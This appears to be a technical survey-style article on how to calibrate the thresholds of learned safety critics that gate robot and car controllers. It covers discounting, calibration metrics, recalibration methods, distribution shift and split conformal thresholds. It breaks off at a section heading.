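# Calibrating the thresholds of learned safety critics when the policy changes the data

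## Safety critics, thresholds and the terms of calibration

A safety critic is a learned function that scores how likely a proposed action in a given state is to lead to a violation. A violation occurs when the system enters a state its designer has declared a failure, such as a walking robot falling or a car hitting a wall. Researchers train safety critics because the conditions that lead to a failure are often hard to specify in advance, even though the failure is easy to recognise. They do this mostly for reinforcement learning, in which a controller improves by trial and error. A safety filter compares the critic's score for each proposed action with a threshold and either accepts the action or switches to a more cautious controller.

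The threshold determines how much protection the filter gives and how often it interferes with the controller. Early designers picked it by hand. Calibration instead sets it from the critic's scores on a calibration set, which consists of labelled examples not used in training. This can give a guarantee on the filter's error rate without a model of how the data arise, but only if new cases resemble the calibration cases. Changing the threshold or retraining the controller can break this condition, because the system then reaches different states.

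### One decision of a filtered car

Suppose a car must reach a goal on a flat field with two obstacles. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) tests a filter on a similar simulated car. At every time step, the task policy, the controller that pursues the goal, receives the car's position and heading and proposes a steering command. The critic scores the proposal. If the score is on the safe side of the threshold, the car executes the command. Otherwise, the backup policy, a controller designed only to avoid violations, picks the command. The car moves, and the loop starts again from the new state.

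The task policy does not need to know about obstacles for this to work, but the filter has to step in early enough. Suppose the car needs four metres to swerve clear. Driving straight at an obstacle from ten metres away is harmless for the moment, because the backup policy can still take over on the next step. Driving on at four metres is a hazard, meaning a proposed action after which the backup policy can no longer prevent a violation.

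### Two kinds of critic

One common critic estimates a discounted probability of violation. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained theirs on the following equation, a Bellman equation, which ties the score of the present action to the score of the next one:

$$Q(s,a) = c(s) + (1-c(s))\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[Q(s',a')]$$

Here $c(s)$ is 1 if state $s$ is a violation and 0 otherwise, $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A violation scores 1, and any other state scores $\gamma$ times the average score of the next state and action. In training, a neural network predicts the left-hand side for recorded transitions, and each update moves the prediction towards the right-hand side. Over repeated updates, a violation raises the scores of the actions that preceded it.

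The other common critic outputs a signed safety margin, where higher is safer. It comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, a method of control theory for working out from which states a system can still avoid failure. The designer supplies a function $h(x)$ that is positive outside the failure states and zero or negative inside them. For the car, $h$ can be the distance in metres to the nearest obstacle. The Hamilton-Jacobi safety value of a state is the smallest margin along the trajectory that follows, provided the controller does all it can to keep that smallest margin large. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, write it, together with its own Bellman equation, as

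$$V(x) = \sup_{\pi}\,\inf_{t}\,h(x_t), \qquad V(x) = \min\{h(x),\ \max_u V(f(x,u))\}$$

where $\pi$ is a policy and $f(x,u)$ is the state to which action $u$ leads. A car that can pass the obstacle with at best 1.5 metres to spare has a value of 1.5, however far off the obstacle is now. A value of zero or less means that no steering avoids contact, so the natural rule is to switch to the backup policy when the proposed action leads to such a state. Some versions also include an opponent. In *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) the value assumes the worst possible disturbances, such as gusts of wind, on top of the closest approach.

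A Hamilton-Jacobi value measures the best outcome that any avoidance policy could achieve from the current state, while a violation-probability critic estimates the probability of a violation if one particular policy continues. In *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020), that policy is the combination of task policy, filter and backup policy that drives the robot, so retraining the task policy changes the critic's correct output.

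### What discounting does to the score

With $\gamma = 1$, and with episodes that end at the first violation, the violation-probability critic's target is exactly the probability of a violation at any later time. Designers still discount, partly because the undiscounted equations have false solutions. In a task that never ends by itself, a critic that outputs 1 everywhere satisfies the first equation even if the car is in no danger. A margin of −100 metres everywhere also satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi equation. A discount below 1 removes these solutions, because each update then multiplies the gap between any two candidate functions by at most $\gamma$, so repeated updates converge on a single answer. *λ-Reachability* (2026) credits the discounted Hamilton-Jacobi equation to 2019 work by Jaime Fisac and colleagues, and *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency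 Collision Avoidance* (2026) proves that its own discounted operator shrinks gaps in this way.

Because of the discount, the critic's score combines how likely a violation is with how soon it comes, so it cannot be read as the probability of a violation. Suppose the car is certain to crash in 50 steps. At a discount of 0.98 the critic's correct output is $0.98^{50}$, or about 0.36, although the probability of a violation is 1. A 37 per cent chance of crashing on the next step, with no danger afterwards, gets the same score.

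The value 0.36 can still be read as an exact probability. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) shows that the mirror-image quantity, a discounted safety value, is the probability of staying safe until a random stopping time. With a discount factor of 0.98, it is as if the drive had a 2 per cent chance of ending at each step, and so lasted 50 steps on average. The value 0.36 is then the probability that the crash comes before the drive ends, an event few users have in mind.

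Discounting distorts the Hamilton-Jacobi value as well. The discounted target that Tabbara and colleagues use is

$$(1-\gamma)\,h(x) + \gamma\,\min\{h(x),\ \max_u Q(x',u)\}$$

which mixes the margin now with the worst margin later. Put the car on sheet ice, ten metres from a wall, sliding 0.2 metres closer at every step with neither brakes nor steering. The true value is 0, since contact is certain. At a discount of 0.98 the discounted value works out at about 3.8 metres, and a filter that switches at zero would see no reason to act. In both examples the error is on the optimistic side. It vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches 1, and *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes a discounted equation built to keep the boundary at zero where it belongs, in close agreement with exact solutions in its numerical tests.

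A discount very close to 1 has its own drawback when the critic is a trained network. Thananjeyan and colleagues plotted their critics around obstacles and found that a higher discount gave earlier warning, but too high a discount spread the risk over so much of the map that safe and unsafe states became hard to tell apart. How much this matters varies with the task. On CartPole, a simulated pole-balancing benchmark, *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found no significant change in performance or accumulated failures when the discount was lowered to 0.98 or raised to 0.995. But in a violation-probability critic, raising the discount from 0.98 to 0.995 changes the score for an inevitable crash 50 steps ahead from 0.36 to 0.78, so a threshold set for one discount can't be reused with another.

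### How the early papers chose their thresholds

Three papers from October 2020 made the safety critic a familiar part of reinforcement learning, but none of them set the threshold using held-out data with a bound on the error. Srinivasan and colleagues used a default threshold of 0.1 and a discount of 0.7, both chosen by cross-validation, meaning they tried values and kept what worked. They advised tuning both during pre-training, where failures are tolerable, because tuning on the real task would be unsafe. Their filter draws several actions from the task policy and discards those that score above the threshold. If none is left, it uses the lowest-scoring action rather than a separate backup policy. To show the threshold's effect, they placed a simulated agent before a narrow bridge between two lava pits. At a threshold of 0.05 the agent took the long way round, and at 0.2 it went straight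 between the pits.

Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned the discount and threshold separately for each task to maximise the ratio of task successes to violations. Their thresholds ranged from 0.05 to 0.35 and their discounts from 0.5 to 0.85. The thresholds act more like limits on how far ahead the filter looks than like tolerated probabilities of violation. A violation that is certain to occur $k$ steps ahead scores $\gamma^k$, and the filter refuses the action only if $\gamma^k$ is above the threshold. The last column of the table can be calculated from the two before it.

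| Setting | Discount | Threshold | Farthest certain violation that triggers a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srinivasan and colleagues, default | 0.7 | 0.1 | 6 steps ahead |
| Thananjeyan and colleagues, open navigation with obstacles | 0.8 | 0.3 | 5 steps ahead |
| Thananjeyan and colleagues, maze | 0.5 | 0.15 | 2 steps ahead |
| Thananjeyan and colleagues, lifting a block out of a group (backup policy that plans with a learned model) | 0.85 | 0.35 | 6 steps ahead |
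| Thananjeyan and colleagues, physical surgical robot | 0.55 | 0.05 | 5 steps ahead |

A setting of two steps may be enough for a simulated point that can turn away from a wall at once, but it would be useless for a car that needs ten steps to stop. The best values unsurprisingly differed between tasks, and there is little reason to expect them to transfer.

In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) came closer to setting the threshold from data. They fixed only a failure budget $\chi$ by hand, the tolerated probability of failure per episode, at 0.03 or 0.05. After each round of training, the algorithm recomputed the threshold as $(1-\gamma)(\chi - \hat V)$, where $\hat V$ is the average number of failures per episode in the previous round. With their discount of 0.99, a budget of 0.05 and a round without failures, the threshold is 0.0005.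 If failures exceed the budget, the threshold becomes negative, no probability can pass it, and the agent executes the lowest-scoring of up to 100 sampled actions. They also deliberately trained the critic to overestimate risk. With a budget of zero, they still counted quite a few failures, which they attributed mainly to the critic's errors early in training.

Designers of filters built on Hamilton-Jacobi values also had to use their judgement. Zero is the right threshold for the exact value, but a learned value has errors, so they added a safety margin of their own choosing. Huriot and colleagues describe earlier filters of this kind as relying on a user-defined threshold, with no formal guidance on how to choose it.

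### A true probability or a bounded error rate

Calibration can mean making the critic's score a true probability, so that one in ten proposals scored 0.1 leads to a violation. It can also mean choosing a threshold whose error rate stays under a stated bound, whether or not the scores are true probabilities. The 2020 papers tended to conflate the two. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that their filtered policy keeps its discounted failure probability below the threshold, but the proof assumes an exact critic. They make this assumption only for the analysis, not in the experiments, and without it a threshold of 0.1 does not guarantee a discounted failure probability below 0.1.

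A threshold can bound the error rate even when the scores are inaccurate. Suppose the car's critic gives hazards scores around 0.36 when every one of them ends in a crash, so the scores are badly wrong as probabilities. If 95 of every 100 hazards still score above 0.2, a threshold of 0.2 lets through 5 per cent of them. If every score were squared and the threshold moved to 0.04, the filter would make the same decisions. The threshold can therefore be set from the ranking of held-out scores alone. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) describes setting it from the scores of held-out unsafe actions so that a new unsafe action gets through with at most a chosen probability. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, a survey by Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), stresses that the underlying method, conformal prediction, requires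 no assumptions about the learned model.

If 2 per cent of all proposals lead to a violation, a critic that outputs 0.02 for every proposal is perfectly calibrated as a probability. But it is useless as a filter, because at any threshold it either accepts every proposal or refuses every proposal.

A filter's miss rate is the share of hazards that it accepts, and its refusal rate is the share of safe actions that it refuses. Suppose the car's task policy makes 10,000 proposals, of which 200 are hazards. If the filter accepts 10 of the hazards, its miss rate is 5 per cent. If it refuses 490 of the 9,800 safe proposals, its refusal rate is also 5 per cent. Only about 0.1 per cent of the actions it accepts are hazards, so reporting that figure instead of the miss rate would make the same filter look much safer. A bound on the miss rate alone is easy to meet, because a filter that refuses every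 action has a miss rate of zero.

Counting violations does not reveal the miss rate either. Thananjeyan and colleagues recorded which policy was in control when each violation happened. The backup policy had already taken over in 83 to 86 per cent of cases in the maze and 95 to 98 per cent in the block-lifting task. On the physical robot it had not taken over in any, so the critic had failed to raise the alarm. The threshold could still be at fault in the cases where the backup policy had taken over. Thananjeyan and colleagues count an alarm that comes too late as a failure of the backup policy, but a late alarm means that the filter had accepted a hazard some steps before.

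### Exchangeability and covariate shift

Inferring a miss rate on new cases from old ones requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, which means that their joint distribution stays the same however they are reordered. If 100 calibration cases and one new case are exchangeable and someone shuffles them, nobody can tell from the data which one is new. Independent draws from a single distribution are always exchangeable, but exchangeable examples need not be independent. If the car makes 101 drives in one day on a road whose grip is unknown, the drives are not independent, because a skid on one makes a skid on the next more likely. They are still exchangeable if their order carries no information.

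Within a single drive, the car's position at one step largely determines its position at the next, so the order of the steps carries a lot of information. Huriot and colleagues say explicitly that the states and actions along a trajectory are not exchangeable. To address this, Tabbara and colleagues record many separate trajectories and build their calibration set by taking one randomly chosen state from each.

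Exchangeability also fails when the new cases come from a different distribution. The mildest form is covariate shift, in which the distribution of states and actions changes but the chance of a violation given a state and action stays the same. Suppose the car's filter misses 2 per cent of hazards on wide streets and 20 per cent in narrow alleys. If nine in ten hazards in the calibration set come from wide streets, the overall miss rate is 3.8 per cent. If the car then drives where half the hazards come from alleys, the miss rate rises to 11 per cent, even though the critic, threshold and physics haven't changed. Rain is not covariate shift if the critic has no input for the grip of the road, because the same position, speed and steering command then carry a higher chance of a crash.

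A new policy or threshold can change the mix of states even when the outside world stays the same, as Tabbara and colleagues concede about their own filter. Whether this change counts as covariate shift depends on what the labels record. If a label records whether the backup policy could still have saved the car, it does not depend on the task policy, so only the mix changes as long as the backup policy stays fixed. If it records whether the car went on to crash under its usual driving, a new task policy changes the probability of a crash label for the same state and action, so the old labels are out of date as well as the old mix.

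## Turning the critic's output into a probability of violation

A critic's score is calibrated as a probability if one in ten of the cases scored 0.1 ends in a violation, and likewise for every other score. With $f(X)$ for the score of a case $X$, and $Y$ equal to 1 if a violation follows and 0 if not, the condition is

$$P(Y=1 \mid f(X)) = f(X)$$

Most safety critics output discounted probabilities or signed margins rather than the probability of a violation. *EigenSafe* (2025) faults critics based on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability for this and argues that a calibrated critic would avoid needless caution.

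A designer can weigh a true probability against the harm from each kind of mistake. If a crash is 1,000 times as bad as a needless refusal, and the backup policy would prevent the crash, the filter should refuse whenever the probability of a violation exceeds about one in 1,000. The critic therefore has to be accurate at very low probabilities, where the data contain few violations.

One option is to train the critic on probabilities from the start. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) does this with a network that estimates the probability of staying safe. Because that probability can become very small over a long task, the network raises its output to a fixed power, 2 or 4 depending on the task. Such a critic can still be miscalibrated, so the more general approach is to leave the critic unchanged and correct its output with a calibration set.

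### Measuring calibration when violations are rare

The oldest tool is the reliability diagram, which goes back at least to the 1970s. The designer sorts held-out cases into bins by score and plots the share of violations in each bin against the bin's average score. A calibrated critic gives points on the diagonal. Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap between the two quantities, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between score and outcome:

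$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\bigl|\bar y_k - \bar f_k\bigr|, \qquad \text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (f_i - y_i)^2$$

Here $n_k$ of the $n$ cases fall into bin $k$, $\bar y_k$ is their share of violations and $\bar f_k$ their average score.

Suppose one proposal in 10,000 leads to a violation. A critic that outputs 0 for everything has an ECE of 0.0001 and a Brier score of 0.0001. A perfect critic scores 0 on both, so each metric differs by only 0.0001 between a useless critic and a perfect one. A reliability diagram can also hide large differences between small scores. With ten bins of equal width, scores of 0.0001 and 0.05 both fall in the first bin and are averaged into a single point near the origin.

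*Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) points out that errors can also cancel within a bin. In a bin from 0 to 0.1, half the cases might score 0.01 and have a true risk of 0.09, while the other half score 0.09 and have a true risk of 0.01. The average score and the average true risk are both 0.05, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, although the critic has ranked the two groups in the wrong order.

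This happens with real data too. On a dataset with severe class imbalance, *TCE* (2023) found small ECE values for several classifiers, but none was well calibrated according to an alternative measure based on statistical tests. Imbalance can also make calibration itself worse. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) found that the calibration error of one standard type of classifier grew as the rarer class became rarer.

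Maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin between the predicted probability and the observed frequency of violations, so thousands of easy cases in other bins don't outweigh a few dangerous ones. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) suggests it for safety applications but warns that it varies a lot when bins hold few cases. High-scoring bins usually hold few cases when violations are rare.

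### Four ways to correct the score

**Histogram binning** divides the range of scores into bins and gives each new case the violation rate of the held-out cases in its bin. Bins of equal width can end up almost empty, so designers usually use one part of the calibration set to choose boundaries that put about the same number of cases in each bin, and the rest to estimate the rates.

Bins with equal counts can hide high-risk cases when violations are rare. Suppose 10,000 held-out cases contain 20 violations, all among the 50 highest scores. With ten bins of 1,000 cases, the top bin has a violation rate of 2 per cent, so every case in it gets a probability of 0.02, even though the rate among the 50 highest-scoring cases is 40 per cent.

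**Isotonic regression** sets the bins from the data. It finds the non-decreasing function of the score with the smallest squared error on the calibration set. For a signed margin, the designer first flips the sign. The algorithm sorts the cases by score and starts with each case's outcome, 0 or 1. Wherever a value is higher than the one after it, the algorithm merges the two and gives both their average, repeating this until the values never fall. Outcomes of 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 become 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1.

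Isotonic regression assigns a probability of exactly 0 to every case that scores below the lowest-scoring violation in the calibration set, which a finite sample can't justify. *Large-scale probabilistic predictors with and without guarantees of validity* (2015) cites reports that isotonic regression often gives miscalibrated probabilities and overfits more than Platt scaling when data are scarce.

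**Platt scaling** fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters:

$$h(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1\,\mathrm{logit}(z))}}, \qquad \mathrm{logit}(z)=\log\frac{z}{1-z}$$

The designer picks $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ to make the held-out outcomes as likely as possible. A signed margin can replace $\mathrm{logit}(z)$. Fitting two parameters takes little data, but the fit is poor if the true relation has another shape. Temperature scaling, a similar method, usually fits only the slope. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) uses it to correct a critic that predicts the failures of language-model agents, and its method intervenes when the corrected probability exceeds 0.6.

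**Venn-Abers prediction**, introduced in *Venn-Abers Predictors* (2012), runs isotonic regression twice for each new case, first with the case added to the calibration set as a non-violation and then with it added as a violation. The fitted values for the new case, $p_0$ and $p_1$ respectively, form an interval. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty based on a recursive Bayesian filtering* (2026) merges them into a single probability, $p_1/(1-p_0+p_1)$.

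The interval widens where data are scarce. Suppose none of 300 held-out cases has a violation. If 99 of them score higher than the new case, the interval runs from 0 to 0.01. If the new case scores higher than all 300, the interval runs from 0 to 1, and the merged probability is 0.5.

### Why a guarantee needs bins

Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020) proved in *Distribution-free binary classification* that no one-to-one correction, meaning one that always gives different scores different outputs, can guarantee calibration for every distribution of the data. For any such correction, there is some critic and some distribution for which the error does not shrink to zero, even with unlimited held-out data. Platt scaling and temperature scaling are both one-to-one, so neither can provide this guarantee.

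If no two held-out cases have the same score, they cannot show whether a separate output for each score is calibrated. Suppose every case has a 50 per cent risk of violation. Alternatively, suppose half of all exact scores always lead to a violation and the other half never do, in a pattern too fine to detect. For example, a score of 0.3141 might always lead to a violation and 0.3142 never. A calibration set of 1,000 would look the same either way, but an output near 0.5 would be right under the first assumption and wrong by about 0.5 for every case under the second. Binning avoids this problem because all cases in a bin share one output, so calibration concerns only the bin's average risk, which the held-out cases estimate directly.

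The second world is far-fetched, and Platt scaling may work well where risk changes smoothly with the score. But the designer is then assuming smoothness, and the proof shows that held-out data alone cannot replace that assumption. The impossibility result does not apply to isotonic regression, because it merges scores.

Venn-Abers prediction has its own exact guarantee if the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable. The new case's outcome is either 0 or 1, so one of the two runs used the correct label, and the value from that run is perfectly calibrated. Nobody knows in advance which run that is. The lane-change study states that the guarantee does not strictly apply to its setting.

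For binning, the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that the expected calibration error (ECE) after correction is at most $\sqrt{K/2n}$ on average, for $K$ fixed bins and $n$ held-out cases. With 10 bins and 10,000 cases, this bound is 0.022, which is far too loose for a threshold of 0.001, so a designer who cares about low risks has to check each low-risk bin separately.

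### How many cases a rare violation needs

Suppose a bin holds 300 independent held-out cases, none of them violations. Histogram binning then estimates the probability of violation as 0. But if the bin's true violation rate were $p$, all 300 cases would be safe with probability $(1-p)^{300}$. This probability falls to 5 per cent when $p$ reaches 0.0099, so the upper bound on the violation rate is about 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. A cautious filter would use that bound instead of 0.

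If the statement has to hold for ten such bins at once, the bound rises to about 1.8 per cent. Gupta and colleagues give a general formula that also covers bins with violations:

$$|\pi_b-\hat\pi_b| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V_b\ln(3B/\alpha)}{N_b}} + \frac{3\ln(3B/\alpha)}{N_b}$$

Here $\pi_b$ is the true violation rate in bin $b$, $\hat\pi_b$ the observed rate, $\hat V_b$ the observed variance of the outcomes, $N_b$ the number of cases, $B$ the number of bins and $\alpha$ the permitted chance of error. In a bin without violations, the observed variance is zero and the bound shrinks in proportion to $1/N_b$ instead of the slower $1/\sqrt{N_b}$. With ten bins of 300 cases each, it is still 6.4 per cent, so the direct calculation is better for a bin without violations.

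The same calculation gives the number of cases that each target requires, at 95 per cent confidence and for a single bin.

| Upper bound on the violation rate | Cases needed if none is a violation | Cases needed if one is a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

The bin's true violation rate also has to be well below the target for the critic to have a fair chance of passing. If the true rate is exactly one in 10,000, the chance of seeing no violations in 29,956 cases is only 5 per cent. At a true rate of one in 100,000, the chance is about 74 per cent.

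### One outcome per episode

These counts are valid only if the cases are independent, and the steps of one episode are not. If the label records whether the car crashes later in the drive, all the steps before a crash share one outcome. Six safe drives of 50 steps each give 300 safe cases but only six independent outcomes, so the upper bound is 39 per cent rather than 1 per cent.

*Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) defines calibration for a predictor that outputs a probability of success at every step of an episode, when the outcome is known only at the end. The paper computes a separate Brier score for each point in the episode, so that each episode counts once. It shows that the predictor with the lowest score is the policy's value function, which for a task that either succeeds or fails is the probability of success given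 the episode so far.

Reinforcement learning has a standard way to learn such a function. The usual training for failure detectors compares the prediction at every step with the final outcome. Temporal-difference training compares it with the prediction at the next step, and uses the outcome only at the last step $T$:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\bigl(f(h_t)-f^-(h_{t+1})\bigr)^2+\bigl(f(h_T)-y\bigr)^2$$

Here $h_t$ is the history up to step $t$, $y$ is the outcome, and $f^-$ is a copy of the predictor that stays frozen between periodic updates. If a robot works well for 400 steps and then drops a mug, the usual method labels all 400 steps as failures. The temporal-difference method lowers the early predictions only to the extent that the later ones are low. The equation has no discount, so its target is an actual probability.

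They tested the method on vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The data came from LIBERO-10, a set of ten long simulated household tasks with 500 attempts per model, and from two physical robot arms, a WidowX (532 attempts at 8 tasks) and a Franka (780 attempts at 13 tasks). Each test held out two or three tasks, and they averaged the results over 21 random splits.

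The main baseline was SAFE, an earlier failure detector that uses the robot model's internal activations and is trained on final outcomes. A second detector used only the probabilities the model assigned to its actions. The table gives Brier scores on the held-out tasks for recurrent networks, which carry memory from step to step. The second column, calculated from the success rates, gives the score for always predicting the average.

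| Model and benchmark | Always the average | Activations, final outcome (SAFE) | Activations, temporal difference | Action probabilities, final outcome | Action probabilities, temporal difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.250 | 0.255 | 0.218 | 0.206 | 0.197 |
| OpenVLA, WidowX | 0.248 | 0.213 | 0.153 | 0.344 | 0.192 |
| UniVLA, LIBERO | 0.085 | 0.162 | 0.100 | 0.152 | 0.107 |
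| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.240 | 0.148 | 0.163 | 0.158 | 0.141 |
| π0-FAST, Franka | 0.250 | 0.288 | 0.215 | 0.243 | 0.228 |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.146 | 0.172 | 0.097 | – | – |

Temporal-difference training lowered the score in ten of the eleven comparisons, though results varied a lot between splits. Averages of the raw action probabilities or their entropy, without any training on outcomes, scored 0.273 to 0.364 on OpenVLA in LIBERO, which was worse than the constant guess.

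The UniVLA row is less encouraging. UniVLA succeeds in 90.6 per cent of attempts, and always predicting that figure scores better than every detector in the row. This may be partly because training gives failures extra weight to make up for their rarity, which pushes predictions towards what they would be if half the attempts failed. True safety violations should be much rarer than UniVLA's failures, which include any task that runs out of time.

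A lower Brier score did not always mean a better ranking of attempts by failure score, and a filter's threshold depends on that ranking. ROC-AUC, a common measure of ranking, is the chance that a random failed attempt gets a higher failure score than a random successful one. With SAFE's activations on π0, temporal-difference training raised ROC-AUC from 65 to 83 per cent. On OpenVLA in LIBERO, ROC-AUC fell from 69 to 65 per cent, even though the Brier score improved.

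### Each probability belongs to one policy

The probability of a violation depends on what the robot does next, so a calibrated score describes only the policy that produced the outcomes. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues also used their predictor to choose among ten sampled actions at each step, which raised OpenVLA's success rate. The predictor was trained on the unmodified OpenVLA, so its probabilities no longer described the improved robot. The mismatch was worse when a predictor was moved to another robot. One trained on OpenVLA in LIBERO had a Brier score of 0.413 on the WidowX arm, worse than the 0.25 that a constant guess of 0.5 would have scored.

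Some corrections carry over to new conditions under stated assumptions. Gupta and colleagues propose a version of binning for covariate shift, where only the mix of cases changes. It weights each held-out case by how common such cases are in the new conditions relative to the old. Suppose a bin holds 900 cases from wide streets, 2 per cent of them violations, and 100 from alleys, 20 per cent of them violations. The bin's violation rate is 3.8 per cent. If half the new cases come from alleys, each wide-street case gets a weight of 5/9 and each alley case a weight of 5, which gives a corrected rate of 11 per cent. The method's guarantee requires known weights between two positive limits, and its error bound grows with the square of the ratio between those limits, here 9 squared, or 81. With estimated weights, the guarantee holds only as the amount of data approaches infinity.

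Label shift assumes instead that violations become more or less common, but the mix of cases within violations and within non-violations stays the same. The designer then multiplies the odds of each calibrated score by the ratio of the new overall odds of a violation to the old. This correction suits a critic trained on data to which someone added crashes until they made up half the cases. If violations are 1 per cent of real cases, a score of 0.5 becomes 0.01. It does not suit the car that moves into alleys, because the alleys' share of violations rises from 53 to 91 per cent.

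Neither correction helps if the label records a crash under the old policy and the new policy drives differently from then on. For that case, *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2025) gives a method for recalibrating value predictions to a target policy, using single transitions that another policy collected. The method groups states by predicted value. For each transition, it adds the immediate reward to the discounted prediction for the next state, and adjusts for how likely the target policy was to take that action. Each group's average becomes its new prediction, and the process repeats until the predictions settle. If a violation gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and all other rewards are 0, the value is the discounted probability of violation.

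The average is still over the states in the old data, and the bound on the error of the values grows if the target policy leads to states that are rare in that data. On recorded data from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the method cut the calibration error by about 22 per cent across eleven target policies. The squared error against the one-step targets hardly changed, because the correction can fix the scale of the predictions but cannot separate states that the original critic scored alike.

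## Setting the threshold by split conformal calibration

Split conformal calibration is the standard way to set a threshold from the ranking of held-out scores. "Split" means that the calibration set is separate from the training data. Bounding the miss rate requires a calibration set that contains only hazards.

### The rank argument

Suppose a higher score means more danger, and the filter refuses every action that scores at or above the threshold. The designer has $n$ hazards that played no part in training and wants the filter to miss a new hazard with probability at most $\delta$. With the $n$ scores in order from the lowest, $s_{(1)}$, to the highest, $s_{(n)}$, the threshold is the $k$-th lowest:

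$$\tau = s_{(k)}, \qquad k = \lfloor \delta(n+1) \rfloor$$

The half-brackets mean that $k$ is the integer part of $\delta(n+1)$.

Now a new hazard arrives. If its score and the $n$ calibration scores are exchangeable, and no two are equal, the new score is equally likely to be the lowest of the $n+1$, the second lowest, and so on up to the highest. Each rank has a probability of $1/(n+1)$. The filter accepts the new hazard only if its score is below $s_{(k)}$, which means that it has one of the $k$ lowest ranks. Therefore

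$$P(\text{miss}) = P(s_{\text{new}} < s_{(k)}) = \frac{k}{n+1} \le \delta$$

With 199 calibration hazards and $\delta = 0.02$, $\delta(n+1) = 4$, so the threshold is the fourth-lowest score. The filter would accept the three calibration hazards that score below the threshold, and a new hazard scores below it with probability 4/200, or 2 per cent.

Picking the threshold that misses 2 per cent of the calibration hazards would be a mistake, because it would miss new hazards more often than that. With 50 calibration hazards, that threshold is the second-lowest score, with one hazard below it. A new hazard falls below it with probability 2/51, or 3.9 per cent, which is almost twice the target.

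The rule works only if $k$ is at least 1, so $n+1$ must be at least $1/\delta$. A miss rate of 2 per cent therefore requires at least 49 hazards. With exactly 49, the threshold is the lowest of their scores, and a new hazard scores below it with probability 1/50. With 48, that probability is 1/49, just over 2 per cent, so even the lowest score is too high a threshold and the filter has to refuse everything. A miss rate of one in 1,000 requires at least 999 hazards.

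Equal scores can only lower the miss rate, because the filter refuses actions that score exactly $\tau$. But they can also make it refuse too many actions. If the four lowest-scoring of the 199 hazards all score 0, the threshold is 0 and the filter refuses every action.

For a critic that outputs a signed margin, the designer instead counts down from the largest margin. If the fourth-largest margin among the 199 hazards is 0.7 metres, the filter accepts an action only if its margin is above 0.7 metres.

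Lindemann and colleagues give the rule in its standard form, which uses a nonconformity score, a number that measures how badly the model did on each calibration example. For a hazard, this can be 1 minus the critic's score. The standard rule takes the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$-th smallest nonconformity score, where the half-brackets now mean rounding up. In the example, that is the 196th smallest of 199, which belongs to the hazard with the fourth-lowest critic score.

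### Warning systems calibrated on a few dozen hazards

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) gave an early statement of this method for robots in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*. Their system warns a human operator instead of overriding the controller, and it calibrates only on past situations that turned out to be unsafe. They asked whether about 30 such situations could guarantee a miss rate of at most 5 per cent, and by the rank argument 19 are enough.

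In their driving test, an existing model predicted where nearby road users would go. The score was the predicted distance to the nearest one, with road users straight ahead counting as closer. They took one random trajectory from each recorded scene to make the cases exchangeable. On nuScenes, a collection of 20-second scenes from Boston and Singapore, they had only 50 to 70 unsafe examples for calibration. The average miss rate over 100 random splits of the data stayed within the bound, and well under 1 per cent of safe situations triggered a warning.

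Their second test used a network that predicts whether a robot will manage to pick up an object. With a target miss rate of 5 per cent, the system missed 5 per cent of failed grasps and gave false alarms on 11 per cent of successful ones. With a target of 10 per cent, it missed 10 per cent and gave false alarms on 4 per cent. When they replaced the network's output with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within the bound, but the false alarm rate rose to between 90 and 95 per cent, because a threshold that flags 95 per cent of failed grasps using a random score also flags about 95 per cent of successful ones.

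Luo and colleagues also proved that having too few hazards forces a rule to refuse many safe actions. Any rule that uses only the ranking of scores and bounds the miss rate by $\delta$ for every distribution must refuse at least a fraction $1-(n+1)\delta$ of safe actions, where $n$ is the number of hazards. With 24 hazards and a target miss rate of 2 per cent, the rule must refuse at least half of them.

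They compare their sample sizes with a standard statistical bound, which would need about 3,700 hazards to confirm a 2 per cent miss rate at 95 per cent confidence. This comparison overstates the advantage of the conformal method, because the direct calculation for a bin without violations, applied to misses, needs only 149 hazards if the filter misses none. That calculation also gives 95 per cent confidence in the threshold in use, while the conformal bound with 49 hazards holds only on average over calibration sets.

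### Calibrating on hazards, safe cases or overestimates

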